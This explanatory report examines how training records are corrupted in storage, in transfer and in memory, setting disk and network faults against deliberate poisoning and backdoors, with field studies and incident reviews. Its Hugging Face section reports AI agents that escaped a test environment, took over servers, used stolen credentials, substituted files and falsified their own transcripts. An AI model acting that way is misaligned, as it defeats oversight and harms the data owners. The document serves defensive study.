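# Corruption of training data in storage, in transfer and in memory: faults, tampering and how they differ

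## The path of a training record and where it can be altered

A training record is one of the stored examples from which a machine-learning model learns its behaviour, such as an image with its label or a passage of text. Between collection and use in training, the record passes through disks, networks and memory chips, and its bytes can change in any of them. The cause may be a fault, such as a worn disk, or tampering by someone who wants the model to misbehave, and it is often impossible to tell which from the changed bytes alone.

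Random corruption means changes caused by faults, regardless of their effect on the model. These changes may be uneven, since one bad region of a disk can ruin thousands of neighbouring records and leave the rest intact. Adversarial poisoning means changes that someone chooses to make the model behave in a certain way. A common aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In a simple example from *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025), an attacker pastes a small magenta square onto some training images and relabels them "airliner". The trained model then classifies a military jet as an airliner whenever the picture contains the square.

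Accidental faults and deliberate tampering can both lead to silent data corruption, which is wrong data that no part of the system reports as an error. Computer scientists have a shared vocabulary for accidents and attacks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, treats faults, errors and failures as threats to both dependability and security. Work on machine learning often covers only accidents or only attacks. For example, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

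### From remote storage to the accelerator

Engineers usually split a dataset into shards, large files that each hold many records. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training text for Apertus, an open Swiss language model from 2025, took up about 63 terabytes in roughly 2,800 shards. The text began as compressed tables. Before training, a program converted it into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Each dataset then consisted of a .bin file, which is a long run of integers, and a small .idx file that records where each document begins.

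At this stage a record may sit in storage for months, where disk faults or anyone with write access can alter it. If a dataset holds only web addresses, the owner of a site can replace the content before anyone downloads it. Conversion adds another risk because it rewrites every record, and a defective processor can write wrong values into a new file that looks normal.

The record next crosses a network. According to *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training* (Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2020), the training machine usually fetches remote data during the first epoch (the first full pass over the dataset) and keeps a local copy, which later epochs read. A fault in network equipment can damage the record on the way, and an attacker who controls the connection can substitute another. Either change is saved in the local copy and affects every epoch, while the remote original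 remains correct.

The record may take yet another form on the local disk. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* describes how Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two machines. They tokenised each record once, packed the tokens into blocks of 2,048 and wrote the blocks to a solid-state drive in each machine, at four bytes per token. Each processor worked on its own share of the records, so damage to one local file would not have affected the other machine's share, but damage to the shared original before packing could have reached either machine.

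When a program reads a file, the operating system keeps a copy in the page cache, a part of main memory for recently read files. Kim and colleagues' corpus was about 4 gigabytes and each machine had 4 terabytes of memory, so the whole corpus stayed in memory after the first read. The cached copy also remains after the program exits. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes a cluster where saved models reload almost instantly for this reason.

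A bit flip, a stored 0 that becomes a 1 or the reverse, can therefore persist in the cache while the disk still holds the right value. Every later read returns the wrong value, even after the training program restarts, until the operating system drops that part of the cache and reads the disk again. Memory faults cause such flips by accident. An attacker can cause them deliberately with Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. When a dataset is too large to fit in memory, other data replaces cached data sooner, which leaves less time for a flip to happen or persist. Murray, Klimovic and colleagues (2021) found in *tf.data* that 13% of training jobs at Google read at least a terabyte, too much to keep in memory.

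A program called the data loader then reads, decodes, shuffles and batches the records. For images, Murray and colleagues describe a loader that extracts a compressed JPEG from the record and converts it into an array of floating-point red, green and blue values for each pixel. It may also crop or distort the picture at random. For text, *Zephon* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) presents a loader that splits a long document into several sequences and merges short ones into a single training example. One damaged document can therefore end up in several examples, and a damaged short text can share an example with sound ones. This loader also handles each record first as a pointer, consisting of a dataset, a shard number and a position, and fetches the content afterwards. If a pointer changes, the loader delivers the wrong record, with its bytes intact. Software bugs and processor faults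 can cause errors at this stage, and so can anyone able to modify the loader's code or a library it uses.

Finally, the loader groups examples into a batch and copies it to an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that does the training arithmetic. The model makes predictions, and the program measures their error and uses it to compute gradients, which determine how far to adjust each of the model's weights. In the image and audio training that Mohan and colleagues studied, each epoch uses every item exactly once, in a new random order, so a record altered in storage influences the model once per epoch, while one altered only in the batch influences it a single time.

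### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what causes the damage, where it can act, what it can change, and what it knows and intends, if anything. The cause can be a fault or a person. A memory chip that flips bits in one machine's page cache affects only the data that passes through that machine, whereas a contractor with the password to the remote storage can reach every shard and, through the shards, every machine that later reads them.

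Attackers and faults also differ in what they can change. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can make arbitrary changes from those with weaker powers. Some can change only part of the data, or must keep their changes inconspicuous enough to pass inspection. Others can add records without being able to read the existing ones, or can affect the data only indirectly. NIST adds a limit specific to labelled data, where the attacker controls an image but not its label. A faulty chip's errors are neither chosen nor disguised, so it may produce an absurd value as easily as a plausible one.

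An attack can succeed by altering very few records. Esfandiari and colleagues cite attacks with a success rate near 98% that altered as little as 0.1% of a dataset, or a thousand images in a million. Those attackers chose their changes, whereas a thousand images altered by a random fault need not push the model in any common direction.

An attacker needs knowledge to choose well what to alter. NIST's scale runs from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the training data and the model's design, through grey-box attacks to black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no such knowledge. The attacker may aim to make the model useless, make it give particular wrong answers, or extract private information. Faults occur without knowledge or intent, but a badly damaged dataset can spoil a model in much the same way as an attack meant to make it useless.

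The last part is persistence, meaning whether the change remains in the stored copy or exists only while training reads it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that training needs only read access to the dataset, so operators can withhold write access. A tampered data loader can still feed altered records to the model, but it cannot save them to storage. This limits the damage to runs that use the loader, but it also makes investigation harder, because anyone who inspects the shards afterwards will find them unaltered.

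### What one flipped bit does

The effect of damage depends largely on the record's form when the damage occurs. A computer commonly stores the brightness of a pixel in eight bits, worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The value 130 is 10000010 in binary, or 128 plus 2. The table shows the effect of flipping one bit in this pixel and in some other values that a record may contain.

| Stored value | Before | Bit that flips | After | Effect on the record |
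|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, 0 to 255 | 130 | worth 1 | 131 | No visible change |
| Pixel, 0 to 255 | 130 | worth 128 | 2 | One dark speck |
| The same pixel as a 32-bit floating-point number, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 0.51 | top bit of the exponent | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | A value that can swamp the whole computation |
| Class label | 3 | worth 4 | 7 | An intact image with the wrong label |
| Token number | 1,000 | worth 1 | 1,001 | A different word or piece of a word |
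| Token number | 1,000 | worth 2³⁰ | 1,073,742,824 | No such token; the program will usually stop |

If 3 stands for "cat" and 7 for "horse", the flipped label marks a good picture of a cat as a horse. Token numbers are also labels, so 1,000 and 1,001 may stand for unrelated words. The effect of a flip in the pixel depends heavily on the stage at which it happens. In the stored image, the worst flip makes a dark speck, but after decoding and scaling, a flip in the same pixel can produce a number about 38 digits long.

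Projects usually store training data compressed to save space, as *Plumber* (2021) notes, and a compressed file is partly a set of instructions for rebuilding the original. Some of its bits give the length of the next piece, or the distance back to an earlier passage that the decoder should copy. If one of those bits flips, the decoder misreads what follows, and the rest of the block may turn to nonsense or become unreadable. An unreadable block produces an error message, but if the flip lands in a stretch of literal text, the block may decode normally with one wrong letter. The index files that Coles and colleagues describe have a similar weak point, because a flip in an offset can make the loader start a document in the wrong place even though the text is undamaged.

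Physically, these are all the same event, one changed bit, so the number of flips is a poor guide to the harm. It also doesn't reflect an attacker's main advantage, which is being able to choose the bit. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 150,528 bytes. If the label adds one more byte, a random flip in the record hits the label about once in 150,000 times, while someone with write access can change the label every time. Learning theory has formal models for both random and chosen changes.

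### Checks on the data

A checksum, such as a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), is a short number computed from data to reveal accidental changes. It offers little protection against an attacker, who can alter the data so that the number stays the same or compute a new one. A cryptographic hash is also a short value computed from data, but nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash. Projects often publish a manifest, which lists a dataset's files with their expected hashes. An attacker who can rewrite both the files and the manifest can get past this check. A digital signature helps against such an attacker. It is a value made with a secret key that lets others check who vouched for the data and that the data is unchanged. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, recommends checksums and hashes for data in storage and transport,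 and signatures for the original data and each revision.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let it repair some bit flips in main memory and detect some others. It protects data only as written to memory, so it does not correct a record that was already wrong when it arrived.

### Altered data and altered weights

Much recent work on silent data corruption in training concerns errors in arithmetic rather than in the training records. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes this corruption as bit flips in a model's weights, intermediate results or gradients. Where the fault occurs also matters here. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the training of small language models. Faults during prediction caused lasting deviations when they affected the calculation of how strongly each word draws on the others.

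Altering a training record affects the weights less directly than editing the weights themselves. The training program correctly computes a gradient from the false example and combines it with the gradients of the other records in the batch, so whoever altered the record can influence what the model learns but cannot set a weight to a chosen value. However, the alteration can affect every model later trained on the same copy of the data.

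Passing hardware faults and altered records need different remedies. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that repeating the latest training step can undo much of the harm from a passing hardware fault. If the batch contains an altered record, repeating the step produces the same wrong update unless the program first reads a good copy. Böther and colleagues compared hashes of whole batches to confirm that training runs on different numbers of GPUs received identical data. If runs with matching hashes still diverge, an engineer can rule out a difference in the data and look for a fault in the computation. Matching hashes cannot rule out a record that someone altered in storage beforehand, because both runs would have received it.

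## Faults on disk: what large field studies measured

Hard drives store error-correcting codes next to the data. If a drive cannot read a sector (usually 512 bytes), it normally returns an error, and the storage system can fetch another copy. Silent corruption, in which the drive returns wrong data without an error, is rarer but more dangerous for a dataset, because training continues on the wrong bytes. Two well-known attempts to measure it date from the 2000s, one at the storage company NetApp and one at the particle physics laboratory CERN.

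The larger study, from NetApp, is *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008). It examined logs from 1.53 million drives over 41 months, starting in January 2004. The drives were in tens of thousands of storage systems at hundreds of customer sites. The logs contained more than 400,000 checksum mismatches, in which a block's data no longer matched its stored checksum.

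### Three classes of corruption

NetApp's systems could detect these errors because they stored 64 extra bytes with every 4 KB block. These bytes held a checksum of the block and its identity (the file it belonged to and its position in that file). The systems also combined drives into RAID arrays, which store parity, a value the system computes from matching blocks on several drives. If one drive fails, the system can use parity to rebuild the lost blocks.

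Bairavasundaram and colleagues sorted the errors by the check that detected them. In a checksum mismatch, the block's bytes don't match its checksum. In an identity discrepancy, the checksum is correct but the block belongs to a different file or position. In a parity inconsistency, every block matches its own checksum, but together the blocks don't produce the stored parity.

These classes of corruption have several causes. Bits can decay on the magnetic surface, but the drive's own codes catch most such errors, so a flipped bit that gets past them may well come from memory or an adapter elsewhere on the path. In a torn write, only part of a block reaches the disk, so a block of text might begin with the new version and end with the old one. A misdirected write puts data in the wrong place, which damages whatever was there and leaves the intended location out of date. In a lost write, the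 drive reports success but never stores the data. Because of a bug, one drive model in the study sometimes confirmed that it had emptied its write cache when it hadn't, and the new data was lost if the power then failed.

A checksum stored beside the data cannot reveal a lost write. Suppose a project corrects a picture's label from 7 to 3. The system computes a new checksum and sends it to the drive with the new block, but the drive writes neither. The disk still holds label 7 and its matching checksum, so the next training run reads the old label without any warning. The record looks the same as if someone had deliberately restored the earlier version.

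The identity note exposes the lost write only if the old block belonged to another file or position. Parity can also expose it. For example, two drives hold the blocks 0101 and 0011, and the parity has a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 0110. A program changes the first block to 0100 and the system updates the parity to 0111, but the first drive loses its write. A later scan computes 0110 from the blocks on disk, which doesn't match the stored parity of 0111. With only one parity drive, the system cannot tell whether the data or the parity is out of date. NetApp's systems recalculated the parity from the data in such cases, to keep the array ready for a drive failure. Here that would destroy the only remaining record of the change, since the system could have recovered 0100 from 0111 and 0011.

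### Nearline and enterprise drives

The study compared enterprise drives, which used the Fibre Channel interface, with cheaper nearline drives, which used SATA.

| Measure | Nearline | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Drives in the study | 358,000 | 1.17 million |
| Drives with at least one checksum mismatch | 3,088 (0.86%) | 767 (0.065%) |
| Median mismatches per affected drive in its first 17 months | about 2 | almost 10 |
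| Share of mismatches found by background scanning | 49% | 73% |
| Drives affected by silent mismatches per year | 0.466% | 0.042% |
| Drives affected by errors that the drive itself reports, per year | 9.5% | 1.4% |

Nearline drives were about 13 times as likely as enterprise drives to develop a mismatch, but some of those mismatches may have come from the adapter that connected each nearline drive to the system. Bairavasundaram and colleagues knew of cases in which the adapter had corrupted the data. The share of drives affected after 17 months also varied among nearline models, from 0.27% to 3.5%. An affected enterprise drive typically had more bad blocks than an affected nearline one, so the researchers suggest replacing an enterprise drive after its first mismatch.

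The other two classes were less common. Identity discrepancies appeared on 365 drives, and parity inconsistencies on roughly a quarter as many drives as checksum mismatches. Their rarity is only partly reassuring for training data, because a lost write leaves an old record in place that looks valid, and a search for garbled text would miss it.

Background scanning, or scrubbing, found many of the errors. About once every two weeks on average, the system read every block on its drives and recomputed the checksums. Without scrubbing, some of the damage would have stayed hidden until a drive failed and the system needed the bad blocks to rebuild the lost data. Even with scrubbing, the system found about 8% of mismatches during such rebuilds. Scrubbing could not check the identity notes, because only the file system had the information about which block belonged where. A lost write that left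 only an identity discrepancy therefore stayed hidden until a program read the file, which for an archived dataset could be months later.

### Clustering in space and time

The 400,000 mismatches came from 3,855 of the 1.53 million drives in the study. Half of those 3,855 drives had three or fewer mismatches, but the average was 104 and the worst drive had 33,000. The worst 1% of the affected drives, about 39, accounted for more than half of all the mismatches.

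Bad blocks also tended to be adjacent. On nearline drives with between 2 and 10 mismatches, more than half of the bad blocks were directly next to another bad block. Among all drives with at least two mismatches, the average run was 3.4 blocks long, and 0.7% of the drives had a run of 1,000 or more, which is about 4 MB of continuous damage. Bairavasundaram and colleagues suggest that the drive may have written such blocks in a single faulty operation.

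The errors also clustered in time. A nearline drive had a 0.66% chance of developing a mismatch in its first 17 months, but once it had one, the chance of at least one more was about 60%. Part of this clustering comes from scrubbing, which finds neighbouring errors within the same minute. To remove that effect, the researchers counted mismatches in two-week periods, and the counts were still correlated up to ten months apart.

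Separate drives could also fail together. In one storage system, 92 drives developed mismatches. If the drives had failed independently, the probability of this would have been below one in a trillion, so a shared adapter or shelf controller is a more likely explanation. In one drive model, the same block numbers went bad on many drives in unrelated systems, which suggests a bug in the hardware or firmware (the software built into a drive). Two copies of a shard can therefore share a fault if they are on the same drive model, especially at the same block numbers.

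### CERN's test

*Silent Corruptions* (Kelemen, 2007) describes fsprobe, a program CERN installed on about 3,500 machines to look for silent corruption. It filled a 2 GB file with a repeating pattern such as 01010101, read the file back and raised an alert if anything differed. It then moved to the next of six patterns, and each round took a little over an hour. By April 2007, fsprobe had written and read 41 petabytes and reported about 1,000 incidents on about 170 machines.

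A report by Bernd Panzer-Steindel of CERN, summarised on the blog StorageMojo, gives different totals. Five weeks of testing on more than 3,000 machines found 500 errors on 100 of them. At fsprobe's pace, 3,500 machines would need more than four months to produce 41 petabytes of traffic, so this report and the 41-petabyte figure probably cover different periods of the same monitoring.

In the five-week test, 10% of the errors affected single bits, 10% affected regions the size of a sector, and 80% affected regions of 64 KB. CERN traced the 64 KB errors to a bug in Western Digital's drive firmware that appeared when the drives were used with a certain make of controller card. Engineers fixed it by updating the firmware on 3,000 drives.

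In one example from Kelemen, a file that should have held only the pattern 11001100 had five 64 KB stretches of 00110011, the pattern from the previous round. Those stretches look like lost writes, with the old data still in place about half an hour after the program tried to replace it. Other corrupted regions held data from several rounds earlier or from elsewhere on the disk. In a training set, a fault like this could put a readable passage from an older file in the middle of a document.

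Kelemen found that the flipped bits correlated strongly with bad memory, even in machines with error-correcting memory, so the disk test had partly measured memory faults. Double-bit errors were three times as common as single-bit errors in his data.

### Ten terabytes of text

Borrill (2026), in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake*, reports CERN's result as 128 MB of corrupted data in 97 petabytes over six months. If both amounts are in binary units, where a megabyte is 2²⁰ bytes and a petabyte 2⁵⁰, that is about 1.2 bytes in a billion. A text corpus of 10 TB, in decimal units, contains 10¹³ bytes, so the expected damage is

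10¹³ × 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ = 12,000 bytes,

or about 12 KB. That is roughly 2,000 English words in a corpus of more than a trillion.

This estimate depends heavily on the choice of test. CERN also checked 33,700 ordinary user files, 8.7 TB in all, and found 22 corrupted. StorageMojo gives an overall rate of about 3 bytes in 10 million, which would mean 3 MB of damage in the same corpus, 250 times the estimate above. One likely reason for the gap is that the user files had crossed the network, and moving a byte from the network to a disk took six memory operations, while the test files never left their machine. Daly (2018), in a talk for BBC Archives, quotes CERN's summary that the error rates are at the 10⁻⁷ level, "but with complicated patterns".

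Those patterns make an average misleading. About one in 1,500 of CERN's user files was bad, but if the 3 MB of damage had been spread evenly, every file would have contained about 77 wrong bytes. The 12 KB estimate is also misleading, because it is smaller than a single 64 KB region. If all the damage came in such regions, about five in six copies of the corpus would be perfect, and the rest would usually have one damaged 64 KB region.

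In the format that Kim and colleagues used, 64 KB is about 16,000 tokens, or eight of their training blocks. That many bad bytes in one place ruin a few documents entirely, whereas the same number spread evenly would put small errors into thousands. If the shard is sorted by source or language, the ruined documents all come from the same source or language. Experiments with random noise can measure how much of either kind of damage a model tolerates.

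Clustering also makes damage harder to find by sampling. The ALICE experiment at CERN has about 200 petabytes of data, more than it can practically scan in full, so Negru, Latchezar and colleagues built a program that regularly checks samples of files. If one file in 1,500 is bad, a random sample of 1,000 files has about an even chance of containing no bad files.

### Newer drives

Applying these rates to present hardware requires a good deal of guesswork. The NetApp study found no clear link between a drive's capacity and its chance of a mismatch, so there is little reason to expect the rate per byte to stay constant as drives grow. Manufacturers' figures are not much help either. In *Empirical Measurements of Disk Failure Rates and Error Rates*, Gray and van Ingen (2007) moved 2 PB through cheap hardware and saw five read errors, although the advertised rate of one in 10 TB implied about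 200. The drives reported these errors, and reported errors are a poor guide to silent ones.

Many training machines now read from flash drives. Between 2024 and 2026, no field study of silent corruption on flash or hard drives appears to have matched NetApp's in scale. *KORAL* (2026), a paper on diagnosing flash drives with language models, cites studies of drives in production that date from 2015 to 2021. Its references from 2024 concern the reliability of different types of memory cell. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists recent reports of silent corruption from Google, Meta and Alibaba, but these are about processors.

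Flash drives can still lose writes, because they also depend on firmware and caches. Borrill points out that NVMe, the usual interface for fast flash drives, allows a drive to report a write as complete while the data is only in a temporary cache. Linux programs call fsync to request that data be stored permanently. If that call fails, three common file systems mark the data as saved anyway, and calling fsync again does not necessarily repeat the write. Two of them, ext4 and XFS, also keep the new version in the page cache, which is held in memory. A program that converts a dataset could therefore retry fsync successfully, read the file back and find it correct, while the disk still holds the old contents. The error would appear only after the cached copy was gone.

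## People with write access to stored training data

Someone with write access to stored training data can do damage comparable to that of lost and misdirected writes, even when every drive does what programs ask of it. Employees, contractors and the programs they run usually hold this access, but a leaked link or a stolen password can give it to outsiders. Three incidents that became public in 2023, 2024 and 2026 illustrate the risk, although none includes a confirmed change to an existing training record.

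### The Microsoft storage link

Microsoft's AI researchers offered code and image-recognition models through a public GitHub repository, with a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the security researchers who found the problem, explains that the link gave access to far more than the models.

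The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that gives access to anyone who has the link. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. This one covered a whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data. Among the private files were backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The token gave full control instead of read-only access, so anyone with the link could overwrite or delete files.

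The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. When that date passed, the team extended the expiry to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled the token on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it.

Wiz describes what an attacker could have done with the link and reports no sign that anyone altered a file. Microsoft (2023) also describes the incident as an exposure of internal information. However, a change made early on would have been hard to trace. People create these tokens on their own computers, so Azure has no record of how many exist. Azure logs their use only if the storage account's owner turns on logging, at extra cost. By default it keeps summary figures for 93 days, about three of the 35 months. Wiz does not say whether Microsoft had turned logging on. Without logs, nobody could have worked out in 2023 who had used the link in 2021.

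It is also unclear how much training data was at risk. Wiz's summary mentions "open-source training data", but the rest of the article describes model files. These were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have used them to infect the computers of people who downloaded them. The incident is indirect evidence about training records, but it shows that a specialist team can publish a writable link to its storage and not notice for years.

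### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged AI training at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance confirmed that weekend that it had dismissed the intern. The company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, as translated in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The project belonged to the commercial technology team, which works on advertising. ByteDance had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university.

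According to rumours, the sabotage caused more than $10 million in damage and disrupted training on 8,000 GPUs. Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* and Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project* report that ByteDance denied both figures and said its commercial operations and large language models were unaffected. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company called the online accounts exaggerated. A possible motive, according to Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference*, is that the intern was apparently unhappy with how the company allocated its resources.

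ByteDance's wording does not make clear whether the intern touched any training data. Interfering with "training tasks" could mean changing the records, the code that runs the training, or the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The only detail about method comes from a recording that mentions uploading "malicious code". it-daily's *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars* notes that, on the day the recording appeared, someone published a claim that it was fake. If the recording is genuine, it points to code rather than data. The incident is good evidence that a junior insider can disrupt training, but not that anyone altered a dataset.

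### From one stolen credential to the rest of the system

An outsider can gain an insider's access by stealing a password or an access token. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes simulated attacks by X-Force Red, an IBM team that breaks into clients' systems at their request to test the defences. In these simulations, one credential often led to several others, because the parts of a training system need to connect to each other.

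Engineers commonly write and run training code in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. A notebook may need to send finished models to a registry, a catalogue from which the company chooses models to deploy. In one simulation, the attackers used a data scientist's stolen login to open a notebook and found the registry's password there in plain text. In another, they started with a credential for the company's code repository and gained control of a machine that ran training. Hawkins writes that such machines frequently hold credentials for the company's large data stores, and sometimes the training data itself.

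Permissions in one part of the system can also undermine those in another. In one simulation, stolen credentials gave read-only access to the machine-learning service but write access to the storage underneath it, which was enough to replace a model. A company could make the same mistake with data by restricting who can edit its dataset catalogue while leaving the shards writable.

X-Force's attackers stole and replaced models, mostly to gain control of more machines. Hawkins mentions manipulating training data as a possible consequence but doesn't demonstrate it. As a defence, he suggests searching storage logs for an account that lists, downloads and then replaces models within a day. A similar search could cover shards, although it would also flag every researcher who downloads a dataset, cleans it and uploads it again.

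### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts datasets and models that many organisations use, so an intruder who edited them could affect training in many places at once. In July 2026, AI agents running OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the agents escaped the test environment and ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face.

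The agents could write to some datasets. One of them found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. Agents then used public dataset repositories to pass commands to the servers they had taken over and to store copied private data. One agent put rows from a private dataset into a public one. A project that trained on every file in such a repository could have picked up these additions. However, neither OpenAI's narrative of the intrusion nor its table of key events includes a change to an existing record in a hosted dataset.

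Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days after the intrusion ended, reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or hosted apps. Since agents had added files to public repositories, the company presumably meant changes to other people's work. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later, more detailed account in which the company says the agents accessed five customer datasets that seemed related to the test, and that no other customer-facing datasets were affected. This is fairly reassuring about the rest of the site, but the quoted passage doesn't explicitly rule out changes to those five.

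These findings depend on how much Hugging Face was able to examine. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes this limit for the company's databases, where Hugging Face found no writes from the servers it checked. He also stresses that the agents had obtained write permissions, whether or not they used them.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, also studied the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They worked from the agents' messages and transcripts and did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. None of their core findings concerns an altered dataset, but they did not independently check the stored data.

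The agents' aims may explain why no altered records have come to light. Hugging Face believed that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Either aim required reading data, and changing training records would not have helped. An intruder who wanted to plant a backdoor could have used the same credentials to alter the records.

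### How deliberate edits differ from disk faults

Tampering differs from a fault mainly in that a person can choose which records to change. Suppose a dataset contains a million images, 1,000 in each of 1,000 classes. A fault that spoils 1,000 images at random will hit about one image in each class, and the model can still learn from the other 999. An attacker can use the same number of changes to relabel every ambulance as a taxi. If the shards are sorted by class, a bad stretch of disk could also destroy many ambulance images, but it would make them unreadable rather than leave them intact with the label "taxi". Experiments with planted documents have found that a backdoor may require far fewer changes.

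An attacker can also change a record without damaging the file, whereas a disk fault may leave a compressed block unreadable. The attacker can open the shard in ordinary software, edit the record and save the result. The software compresses the data again and updates the index, so the shard loads normally even if the new record is longer than the old one.

The storage system's checksums don't protect against an attacker with write access. If someone changes a label from 3 to 7 through the normal interface, a system like NetApp's computes a new checksum for the block and updates the parity to match, so every later scrub will find no error. The attacker can also recompute any unsigned checksums that the project keeps beside the data.

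Deletion can be even harder to notice than a false label, because all the remaining records are genuine. If a dataset contains 10,000 pictures of stop signs, 200 of them taken at night, an attacker who deletes those 200 may produce a model that misses stop signs after dark. A fault that destroyed 200 pictures at random would remove only about four of the night scenes. Counting the files would reveal the attacker's deletion, unless the attacker had added 200 more daytime pictures to replace them.

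An attacker can also change a shard shortly before training and restore the original afterwards. An investigator who opens the shard later will then find nothing wrong, as with a tampered data loader. Version histories and access logs can expose the change, but only if the attacker cannot edit them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

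OpenAI also describes how an agent caused a software package cache in the company's own systems to store the agent's file under the name of a trusted one. Any program that requested the trusted file could have received the substitute, although OpenAI found no evidence that this happened. The same substitution would work equally well on a dataset shard, and a training run could then read false records from a file with the right name.

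Write access has limits, however. A change to the remote original doesn't reach machines that already hold a local copy, and anyone who compares the two will see the difference. Cleaning and filtering may remove a planted record before training. An attacker who can write but not read has to guess what the dataset contains. The Microsoft link also allowed reading, so its holder could search the files before deciding what to change.

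### Little public evidence

NetApp could count its checksum mismatches because its systems looked for them automatically. There is no comparable count of deliberate changes to training data, and the Microsoft, ByteDance and Hugging Face incidents add no confirmed example of an altered record. One explanation is that intruders seldom want to alter training data, since passwords and private files are of more immediate use to them. The Hugging Face incident is consistent with this, but it is only one case. Another explanation is that people do alter records and nobody notices, because the files load normally and the checksums match. The Microsoft incident makes this hard to rule out, since a storage account can stay writable for years without detailed logs. With almost no record of past attacks, risk estimates have to be based mainly on how easily people can get write access.

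## Errors in file transfer that the network does not catch

A training record can also change on its way from one machine to another, even if both disks work and nobody has tampered with either machine. The network carries a shard as a series of packets of up to about 1,500 bytes, and two standard checks cover every packet. The Ethernet CRC covers it on each link, the cable between one device and the next. The checksum in TCP, the protocol that splits data into packets and resends any that get lost, covers the whole route from sender to receiver. Like other checksums, both protect against accidents but not against someone who deliberately substitutes a download.

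### How a damaged packet gets a valid CRC

The Ethernet CRC is four bytes long, so a thoroughly garbled packet has only about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching it. However, Jones (2015), in *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail*, explains that the CRC protects packets on the cables but not inside the switches, the devices that forward packets between machines. A switch discards any arriving packet whose CRC is wrong. It computes a new CRC for each packet it forwards, because it may have changed part of the packet, for example to add a warning about congestion.

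Suppose a packet containing the class label 3 arrives intact at a switch. The switch checks the CRC and stores the packet in memory, where a fault turns the 3 into a 7. The switch then computes a new CRC from the altered packet, so the packet passes the next machine's check. Some switches start forwarding a packet before all of it has arrived, so they cannot give it a new CRC. But when the outgoing port is busy, these switches also have to store the packet first, and the same error becomes possible.

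The TCP checksum should reveal the change, since the sending computer calculates it and an ordinary switch does not change it. But it is much weaker than the CRC. The sender adds up the packet's contents as 16-bit numbers and bases the checksum on the total, so the order of the numbers makes no difference. If a packet holds the tokens for "dog bites man" at four bytes each, and a fault swaps the first and last, the packet reads "man bites dog" and has the same checksum. Shannigrahi and Partridge, in *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet*, add that the checksum misses extra or missing 16-bit zeros. When a fault splices parts of several packets together, the checksum can be as weak as a 10-bit sum.

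A single flipped bit always changes the total of a packet's 16-bit numbers, but two flips can cancel out, for example when a bit worth 4 goes from 0 to 1 in one number and from 1 to 0 in another. Two random flips have about a 1 in 32 chance of cancelling, because the second must hit the same one of 16 positions and go the opposite way. A thoroughly garbled packet has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing the original total.

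The TCP checksum may have the same gap as the CRC. Partridge (2020) mentions unpublished work on middleboxes, which are devices such as firewalls that may alter packets as they pass. Middleboxes used to adjust the checksum only for their own changes. Some now seem to recompute it from scratch, so a packet that the middlebox has damaged still gets a valid checksum.

### How often packets fail the TCP checksum

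*When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (Stone and Partridge, 2000) examined two years of recorded internet traffic. Between 1 packet in 1,100 and 1 in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum, even on links where the CRC should have missed only one error in 4 billion. Most of the damage must therefore have happened outside the links.

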